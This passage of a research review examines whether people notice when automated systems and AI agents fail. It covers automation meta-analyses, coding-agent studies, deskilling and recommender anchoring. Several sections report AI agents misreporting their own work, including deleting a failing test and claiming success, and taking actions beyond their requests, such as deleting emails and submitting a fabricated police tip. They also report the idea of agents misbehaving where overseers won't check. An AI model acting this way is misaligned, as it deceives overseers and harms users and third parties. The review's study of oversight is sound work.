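A tau of 1 means that every step up in automation improved the results, and −1 means that every step made them worse. Three designs form three pairs, so if the most automated design gave significantly better results than the other two, and those two were tied, tau would be 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Tau measures how consistent the effect is, not how large it is.

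| Result as the machine does more | Experiments | Average tau | Direction in individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine works | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no effect, 1 worse |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 no effect, 1 better |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 no effect, 2 better |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |

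The benefit in ordinary use is the clearest result. The disadvantage after a failure is also statistically significant, but the failures were complete breakdowns, after which people had to resume the task by hand. This mainly tests how well people take over, since they don't need to notice anything subtle when a machine has stopped working.

Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening in the task, is a closer measure of noticing. The researchers assessed it through direct tests of what people knew and through mistakes such as following wrong advice or missing a problem the machine hadn't flagged. The evidence for a loss is weaker here, because six of the 11 experiments found none and the average effect barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

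### A boundary at the point of choosing

In the meta-analysis, people seemed much more vulnerable to a machine's failure once the machine went beyond analysing information to selecting an action. The researchers' explanation is that people stay more aware when they choose the action themselves. The pilots who had to sketch their own routes may have benefited in the same way, since choosing each waypoint made some of them question the storm forecast.

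For the traveller, the boundary lies between a sorted list and a pick, which is about where the narrowing hypothesis predicts trouble.

The statistical support for the boundary is weak, though. Only two of the six experiments that compared machines on either side of it measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's four authors had worked on both. The average tau in those two was −0.90, compared with −0.34 across all the experiments. The researchers also found the boundary by looking for patterns in the data afterwards, so it needs to be tested on new data.

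The meta-analysis also casts doubt on the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. It recommends that people keep at least part of the choosing and acting when it is very important that they can take over after a failure.

### The dispute over trained crews

Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that those four gave little support to the trade-off. Three measured situation awareness and found no effect. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people worked by hand after a breakdown, and it found no effect either.

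They also doubted that real machines fit on a scale. They quoted a 2013 report for the FAA on airlines that had set rigid levels of automation for their pilots. Several of the airlines dropped the levels because pilots switch features such as the autopilot and the automatic throttle on and off independently. AI assistants may be even harder to place on a scale, because the same product can list restaurants, recommend one dentist and buy a train ticket within a few minutes.

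In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) then tested the predictions with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer system helped the crews follow procedures for testing the plant's pressure-relief equipment. The experiment compared three degrees of automation with doing the work by hand. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on handling failures didn't appear.

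Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that the failure in the simulator was a valve that didn't close, while the computer system helping the crews kept working. A good assistant may well help people handle a broken valve, but the experiment didn't test whether they would notice if the assistant itself gave them a wrong step, which is the case that matters for misaligned assistants.

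They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which asked how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the supposed trade-off. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, because they reported more out-of-the-loop problems when the system did more.

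Another objection was that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal differences in how they handled failures. A sample this small could explain why some effects were missing, but it can't easily explain the rise in situation awareness, which Jamieson and Skraaning describe as large. The dispute over that rise therefore depends on whether they measured the right thing.

Wickens and colleagues accepted that the 2014 meta-analysis lacked experienced operators in realistic settings, and called the question open. This gap may matter less for consumer assistants than for power plants. A traveller checking a ticket has no licence, crewmates or written procedure, so in these respects she is more like the students than the crews. But booking a flight is also unlike the fast-moving control tasks many of the students performed.

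### When automated choosing helped

One of the 18 experiments goes against a simple version of the boundary. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people do a complex simulated control task. The researchers divided the task into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and assigned each part to the person, the computer or both. The automation failed several times.

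When the computer helped select the option, people had higher situation awareness and less work, but performed only slightly better. Automating the last step, carrying out the choice, helped most while everything worked. It also did the clearest damage, because people who no longer carried out the task recovered worse when the automation failed.

Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This result should worry anyone who wants assistants to show more options. Perhaps comparing options took time that people needed for watching the situation.

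Limited attention could explain these results. People who don't have to select an option can spend more time on the displays, while people who have to produce options and also weigh the computer's have less time for everything else. If so, whether freeing attention improves oversight depends on where people direct it. The people in this experiment had displays to watch and a task to perform, but a traveller whose assistant has chosen her flight may turn to her email instead of checking the choice.

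Situation awareness also differs from detecting misalignment. It means knowing the state of the task, such as which targets are approaching or how much fuel is left. A user could know every detail of her trip without knowing that a cheaper flight existed. Endsley and Kaber's experiment therefore can't show that automated selection makes a biased assistant easier to catch, though it does show that the number of options a person handles is a poor measure of how well she is following events.

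Information that stays on screen beside the machine's action can help. In a more recent simulation of air traffic control, 192 people dealt with aircraft on course to come too close together. For some people, the computer highlighted these conflicts but left them to resolve. For others, it resolved the conflicts itself, and another group got both kinds of help. The automation failed only once.

Highlighting that showed the machine's analysis, when it still worked, helped people notice that the machine had failed to resolve a conflict. People who had both highlighting and automatic resolution noticed the failure about 24 seconds sooner than people who had only automatic resolution, and they were 8 percentage points less likely to miss it.

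When their aid failed, people who relied on highlighting alone were 42 points more likely to miss the failure than people with automatic resolution. When both aids failed together, the miss rate was 15 points higher than with automatic resolution alone. People had apparently relied on the highlighting to decide where to look.

This suggests that the danger can begin before a machine selects an action. The highlighting selected no action, yet its single failure was the hardest to notice. A list of flights that omits the cheapest one fails in much the same way. A traveller who uses the list to decide where to look may be less likely to notice the omission than to notice a strange purchase.

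### The argument about AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell and colleagues, August 2026) applies this older research to AI agents. It argues that supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Companies and regulators often propose keeping a "human in the loop", someone who monitors the system and can step in. In practice this is frequently the user, who has to judge the agent's steps and anticipate their consequences while pursuing her own goal.

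An agent also produces plans, reasoning, searches and messages to other programs faster than most people can review them. If it repeatedly stops to ask for permission, people can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. An agent that asks more often therefore doesn't necessarily get more oversight. Forty approval requests also wouldn't let the traveller compare her options as a list of forty flights would.

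None of the paper's claims about people rests on new data. It is a position paper, and it describes its own contributions as a review of earlier research, an argument and a set of proposed remedies. The claims differ in how much support they have from other people's work:

- The evidence for complacency and automation bias is the strongest, though much of it comes from cockpits, control rooms and clinics.
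- Studies and personal accounts of programmers support the claims about approving an agent's work without much scrutiny.
- The claim that long use of AI weakens thinking draws partly on what the paper itself calls initial evidence, including a study of brain connectivity in people writing essays.
- The idea of a feedback loop between tired users and the training of AI systems is a warning about what could happen.

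In this feedback loop, a tired user would approve a plan because its summary reads well. The company would count the approval as a success and train the next version on it. That version would write more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim, so users would check them even less. This could happen without anyone intending it, as long as companies reward approval and approval no longer shows that a user has checked the work.

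Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user is supposed to authorise. Following a many-step plan as it unfolds is harder than judging a document. This difference is real, but people can fail to evaluate search results too. In the bookshop experiment, readers who used the search page missed nearly all of the promotion.

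Mitchell and colleagues recommend better interfaces, breaks, staff rotation, and training people to read AI output sceptically and notice when their own attention lapses. The recommendation to train people also conflicts with earlier evidence, from which Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training can't prevent automation bias. Training might still reduce the bias, or work better with agents than it did with older decision aids, but Mitchell and colleagues would need new experiments to show this.

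### Failures that look like good service

All these experiments depend on failures that researchers could define and score, such as an automatic monitor missing a malfunction or a supposed AI putting a mammogram in the wrong category. Participants had no particular reason to think that the machine served anyone else's interests. Unlike the traveller who finds that she overpaid, they also didn't have to work out why the machine had failed.

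A misaligned pick, such as the $340 ticket, can look like good service. The people in the 1993 experiment caught failures very efficiently when they had nothing else to do, because the evidence was on the screen. The traveller can't catch the bad pick by studying her receipt more closely, because the receipt doesn't show the $300 fare.

An assistant's honest mistakes may even help its user notice a bias. In that experiment, people stayed alert when the automation's reliability kept changing. If an assistant occasionally books the wrong date, its user has a reason to check its work, and she may find an inflated fare while checking. If the company fixes the mistakes but leaves the bias, she has less reason to check.

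Misalignment should be easier to notice than the failures in these experiments in one respect. The air traffic computer failed once, whereas a biased assistant may repeatedly favour options that earn a commission. But this repetition helps users notice the bias only if they compare the assistant's picks with other options.

A planted failure also happens whether or not anyone is watching, whereas Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer will skip could misbehave only there. They cite research in which agents concealed failures by making up files or replacing sources they couldn't reach. That research shows that agents can give misleading accounts of their work, but not that they time a bias to avoid a particular user's checks.

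One of their proposals is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the user catches them. A user who catches a wrong date or a missing file is paying attention, but she could still accept the $340 fare every time. Testing whether she notices misalignment would require planting picks whose only fault is that a better option existed, and giving her some way to find that option.

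## Can users spot a bad choice after an agent has acted?

One experiment came fairly close to testing whether users can spot a bad choice after an agent has acted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let AI agents trade its employees' belongings, gave some employees a weaker agent, and afterwards showed those employees what a stronger agent had got for them. The employees had asked the agents to trade but had no say in any deal. Researchers have tested this kind of choice much more thoroughly than actions that agents take without any request.

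### Four markets for the same belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Claude agents then advertised the items on the company's messaging system, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. In the market whose results were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

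Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two of the markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Participants didn't know until the end which market was real or how the four differed.

| Measure | Stronger model compared with weaker |
|---|---|
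| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 against 4.06 |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher, not significant |

The median price was only $12, so these gaps weren't trivial. Someone who made five deals, which was close to the average, would have lost about $13 by having the weaker agent. In one case, the same seller's agent sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when the agent was Haiku and $65 when it was Opus.

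Before filling in a survey, participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets. They ranked the four sets of results from best to worst. Twenty-eight participants had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results. If people had ranked the two at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

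The gap arose because the Haiku agents bargained less well. Nobody had instructed them to favour the other side, so Project Deal didn't test whether people notice misalignment. But an agent that overpaid by $2.45 to earn a commission would have left its owner with the same result, and owners who don't notice a loss have no reason to ask what caused it.

People in Project Deal mostly missed the gap even with all four results side by side. The traveller could see her $40 loss once she saw the other fares because the flights were nearly identical. In Project Deal, a person might have sold a bike in one market and bought some books in another. Only 44 items, fewer than one per participant, sold in both mixed markets with a different model selling them in each. Many people were therefore comparing different collections of goods, and their tastes could easily outweigh a few dollars.

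This also makes the rankings an imperfect measure of noticing. A participant could see that she had overpaid for a lamp and still prefer the market where she got it. The group was also small. If 70% of people would rank the stronger agent's results higher, a test with 28 people would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time.

Buyers who told their agents to negotiate aggressively didn't pay significantly less than other buyers, so they couldn't assume that their instructions had protected them.

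One bad choice was obvious, however. An agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. He could see the problem without knowing about other people's deals because he could compare the purchase with his own snowboard.

### Code that passes the checks

By running the code, programmers can test an agent's work more directly than most shoppers can. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well programmers do this by giving 36 people six short Python tasks. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it on examples or question the agent. Here too, the agent chose how to write the function without consulting the participant.

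Each function had to pass a set of automatic checks before participants could hand it in. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Each person got two correct functions, two with a defect that the checks missed, and two with a defect that made the checks fail and produced a comment pointing to the problem.

Participants repaired 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a known outcome. The rate was 28% in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after people had seen how their first solutions did. It ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

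In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After participants saw their first results, their average confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09. Half of the functions that passed the checks at the start were defective, which is probably far more than programmers meet at work. Participants couldn't have known this in advance, but the feedback gave them a reason to be less sure.

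Carelessness explains only some of the misses, because most participants did more than run the required checks.

| How far the participant got | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

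(Participants repaired two more defects in other ways, such as by reading the code.)

In one task, the function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example, or even running a sensible test of cancelled charges, would not necessarily reveal this. A participant had to find the mistake in the code or think to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

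In 23 of the 71 cases, people did only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In another five, they produced a result that revealed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. The repair rate for silent defects rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not significantly associated with success.

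The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference may be time spent repairing the code, so it doesn't prove that slower checking would have found more defects.

### Why a visible failure gets attention

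Participants readily identified the visible failures, which were hard to miss because a comment described the problem and participants couldn't hand in the function until the checks passed. The comparison between silent and visible defects mainly shows how much detection depends on something other than the user pointing out the problem.

A failed check alerts the user that the output differs from what it should be, and often shows her where to look. If the result looks plausible instead, she has to think of what might be wrong before she can look for it.

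When an agent's work passes a check, the user has a good reason to stop looking for defects. Suppose 10% of an agent's functions are defective and the checks catch half of those. A function that passes then has about a 5% chance of being defective, and another ten minutes of testing may no longer seem worthwhile. One participant said he assumed his solution was correct when the example and the checks both passed. Another noticed that the supplied example didn't cover one of the requirements, tested that requirement herself and found the defect.

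Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said they didn't look through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". Another had become more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

This extra care may not last. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. Still, the pattern fits the earlier research on complacency, in which people monitored a machine less when it performed consistently.

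Showing users more of an agent's work may not correct their confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found errors faster with a redesigned activity record, but they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

The traveller's $340 ticket is like a silent defect, because it would pass a check of the name, date and destination.

### How people supervise agents at work

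People in an experiment do a limited number of tasks and know that researchers are watching, but records of everyday programming show how people supervise agents over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can let it proceed without asking.

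People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. This is some evidence that people keep monitoring after an agent stops asking for approval. But the people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who gave up after ten, and they may attempt harder tasks that go wrong more often.

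Users also interrupt mostly because of visible problems or changes of plan. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. In other cases, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. The five most common reasons did not include the agent seeming to serve somebody else's interests.

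Approval figures are even harder to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. This high rate may reflect inattention, but it doesn't prove it. If 7% of requests were bad, a user who read and judged every one perfectly would approve 93%, and so would a user who rejected 7% at random. To tell these users apart, somebody would have to find out which requests deserved rejection.

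In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers reported watching an agent's output and intervening when needed. Respondents wanted agents to stop and check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). The survey suggests that developers want check-ins at the points where they have seen agents go wrong. That is sensible, but it gives no protection at points where agents have gone wrong unnoticed.

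### Counting the mistakes that users object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used an AI model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They then made a second pass to remove claims that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118 episodes. They call these misalignment, but their definition includes incompetence as well as departures from what the developer wanted, so it is much broader than a conflict between the agent's aims and the user's interests.

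In 38% of episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction. In 27% it misread what the developer meant, and in 23% it misreported its own work, often by announcing success too early. In 10% it went beyond the request, for example by changing code when the developer had only asked a question. An episode can fall into more than one category. In most of these cases, the agent made a choice without consulting the developer or did more than was asked while working on a request.

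In about 90% of episodes, the only harm to the developer was lost effort or trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. But Tang and colleagues argue that this doesn't show the agents were safe, because developers often stopped mistakes before they spread. Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution. In 91% of those, the agent corrected the problem after the developer objected. In 3% the agent corrected it on its own, and in the remaining 6% or so the developer took over.

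That 91% partly reflects how the researchers counted mistakes. They included a mistake only if the developer objected to it, so they left out any that an agent fixed first. The figure also applies to fewer than one episode in ten. It can't show how often agents need correction, let alone how often users notice that they do.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts and interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of the time. These users were clearly not passive, but a high rate of objections could mean either that they noticed most mistakes or that there were many more mistakes to notice. The data also don't include bad choices that a developer accepted without comment or quietly repaired herself.

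Developers objected less often in sessions where they delegated more. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per turn when developers worked with the agent inside a code editor, and 0.051 when they gave it broader tasks through a text-based command line. But when the command-line agents did damage, it more often reached the wider project or systems outside it. These results are consistent with people noticing mistakes later when they delegate more, but the two groups also used different agents for different tasks.

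A user who reads only the agent's summary will miss some mistakes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed 8,600 sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent that was supposed to update a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to work, then reported the job as complete with a green tick. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but somebody had to read past the report to find it.

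### Actions nobody asked for

No controlled experiment seems to have tested whether users notice when an agent does something they didn't ask for. The closest studies measure how people feel about agents that do too much, or how noticeable people expect such behaviour to be.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. Students trusted the agent least when it had to write and send an email to a professor, at 3.1 out of 5, and their wish for it to ask before acting averaged 4.65. They felt what the paper calls "delegation regret" about actions the agent took without showing them first, even when they rated the result as successful. The students knew about the actions they regretted, so the study shows that people care about being asked, but not that they can tell when an agent has failed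 to ask.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to read short descriptions of agents' failures in 23 categories and rate how serious and how noticeable each would be. The users generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61). Serious failures that they thought would be hard to notice included getting around security controls and taking consequential actions without permission.

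These are opinions about noticing, and each category had only 14 to 17 raters. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. Mittal and colleagues link experienced users' lower severity ratings to a known difference between learning about a risk and living through it. The difference in noticeability also has a simpler explanation. People can report experiencing a failure only if they noticed it, and those who missed it would say it had never happened to them.

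People also fail to recall some failures until prompted. When Mittal and colleagues asked for an example without prompts, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure. Of the 16 people who read about overly flattering agents, 13 said they had experienced this, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents acting outside their authority in 19.2% of test runs. That figure doesn't show how many users would have noticed.

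The best-known incidents came to light in different ways. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had followed the same procedure for weeks with a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait was apparently lost when the agent condensed its working memory. The agent started deleting messages. Yue saw this but couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to her computer.

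In another case, a law professor's agent was supposed to renumber pages but deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent then admitted what it had done. Even without that admission, the professor would have discovered the loss when she next needed her notes.

A false police tip took much longer to find. On July 18, 2026, during one of Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, invented an eyewitness account and submitted it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and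 submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The task was therefore very loose, and the model chose to submit the tip without consulting anyone.

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the police system's notification went to spam, and neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, but the police called the delay unacceptable. The tip might have stayed hidden if Anthropic had not kept and searched the logs.

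These three cases can't show how often users notice, because nobody can report an incident they haven't discovered. They do suggest that whether users notice depends on where the effects appear. Yue was watching her inbox and the professor needed the files, whereas the tip affected a police department unconnected to the test.

None of the three actions was strictly unrequested, since someone had given each agent a task. An unrequested action could be easier to notice than a bad choice within a task, because the action itself is unexpected. If the traveller's assistant found a wedding invitation in her email and booked a flight, she would see a $470 charge she couldn't explain, and could tell something was wrong without knowing any other fare. But if it declined the invitation for her, she might not find out until the bride asked why she wasn't coming.

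## Does long delegation wear away the user's own standard of comparison?

The traveller would still notice an unexplained $470 charge, however long she had used her assistant. But she can notice an inflated fare only if she has a standard to compare it with, and she may lose that standard if she leaves her bookings to the assistant for years. She could lose track of what else is on sale, get worse at judging flights, or gradually come to want the kind of trip the assistant books. Seeing all forty flights again would immediately restore her knowledge of what is on sale, and practice might restore her skill, but the list couldn't show her that her tastes had changed.

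### Knowing what else there is

The user's sense that $330 is a normal fare came from past trips. After two years of receipts from the assistant, that sense will come mostly from the assistant's picks, so a regular overcharge will seem normal, though one look at a full list of fares would correct this.

With films or books, a user may lose sight of whole kinds of options. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents' picks for people with people's own picks. The first study used the Facebook profiles of 1,000 Americans. The researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o two pages that a person already followed and asked which the person should follow next. A generic agent knew nothing about the person, while a personalised one knew their age, their gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their status updates. As a baseline, the researchers chose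 one page from each pair at random.

In the second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Agents running on GPT-5-mini picked the same number from the same catalogues. The personalised agent worked from a summary of the person's ChatGPT history. The table shows how many standard deviations the agents' choices were from the human baseline.

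| | Facebook pages, generic agent | Facebook pages, personalised agent | Catalogues, generic agent | Catalogues, personalised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness (choosing less popular things) | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Spread across topics | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | about 0 |
| Spread in character | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

("Spread in character" means how much the personalities of a page's followers varied in the first study, and how much the items' descriptions varied in the second.)

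The generic agent favoured popular things, which makes people more alike, although a set of popular films can still cover many genres. The personalised agent stayed closer to what made each person unusual, but it also tended to stay within that person's most typical tastes. Suppose someone picks thrillers 60% of the time and documentaries 40%. An agent that always picks a thriller matches her choice 60% of the time, while one that mixes the two randomly in her proportions matches it only 52% of the time. An agent trying to be right about each film will therefore give her only thrillers, and she would have no reason to object to any one of them.

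The personalised agent's narrowing was fairly small in both studies, but it grew when agents chose one item at a time. One agent saw the choices a person had made from a catalogue and added more. When it picked everything at once, its spread across topics was 0.39 standard deviations below that of a random selection, close to the 0.36 for people's own choices. When it picked one item at a time and added each pick to the history it worked from, its spread was 1.72 standard deviations below random. An assistant that picks one film a week and learns from its earlier picks would work in much the same way.

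No participant in these studies used an agent long term, so the studies show what agents would choose, but not whether people's own knowledge or tastes would narrow as a result. Reassuringly, showing some participants catalogues that ChatGPT had sorted, either for a general audience or for them personally, made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. These participants could still see all 150 items, though, and had not been delegating the choice beforehand.

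Evidence from real shops is mixed. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of the Chinese shopping sites Jingdong and Taobao, in which personalised recommendations reduced the variety of products people saw and made them worse at choosing the products experts rated best. The survey also describes experiments in which a recommender increased the variety of products shoppers considered.

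### Skill without the machine

Loss of skill seems to be the only one of these losses that anyone has measured over months, in a study of doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. From late 2021, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

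Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The patients also changed, so this may not be only a loss of skill. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists and nearly doubled the number of procedures in the study. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences could remain. Adenoma detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as one would expect if those earlier rates were partly luck. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel,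 which can strongly affect what they find.

With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, but a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for would produce the same result.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of such software. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

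| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither group of Norwegian doctors did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. A modest loss is still possible, because the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five points, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

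Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so they may have searched less carefully on days without it, then recovered once it was permanently removed. If so, they had stopped using an ability, which is easier to reverse than losing it.

The longest study had a similar result. An October 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes three years of follow-up at one Japanese centre, where doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall. The doctors who had found the most adenomas at the start improved. But the research team included developers of the software, and a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), disputes the editorial's conclusion. In the same data, doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without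 the software than with it. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. A user could similarly stay good at checking whatever her assistant displays, such as the fare, but stop looking at the refund terms.

Users may also gain other skills in exchange. Doctors who leave the spotting to software, for example, may get better at exposing hidden parts of the bowel. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation and argue that it becomes unsafe when hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need if the software is absent or misleading. Replying to this and other letters, three of the Polish study's researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of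 deskilling.

These doctors kept examining patients themselves, with or without the software. A traveller whose assistant does all the booking gets no practice comparing fares, so she could lose more skill than they did. Someone who has never compared fares has no skill to lose and may never acquire any.

### Ratings that follow the display

Many recommenders tell people how much they will like something. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) tested whether this affects how much people say they liked it. In the study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Before rating it, all but a control group of 29 saw a recommender's supposed prediction of their rating. The researchers had made up this prediction, which was either 1.5 or 4.5. Some people also read that the system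 was still in early development.

People's own ratings moved towards the made-up number they were shown. Two further experiments also found that displayed ratings influenced people's own. One of them used predictions from a working recommender, which the researchers then raised or lowered. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), reports that the shift was proportional to the distortion and depended on how reliable the system seemed.

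An earlier experiment, *Is seeing believing?* (2003), asked people to rate films again. Their ratings were very consistent when they saw no predicted rating, but moved towards the prediction when they saw one that was a point too high or too low. So the display shifted their answers even though they had a standard of their own. However, the same study found that users could detect systems that manipulated predictions, which is evidence that people can still notice some problems after their standard has shifted.

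Companies often judge a recommender by how closely its predictions match users' later ratings. If the predictions pull those ratings towards them, the system will seem more accurate than it is. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that correcting the ratings afterwards was "very problematic", probably because the size of the pull differs between users and between items.

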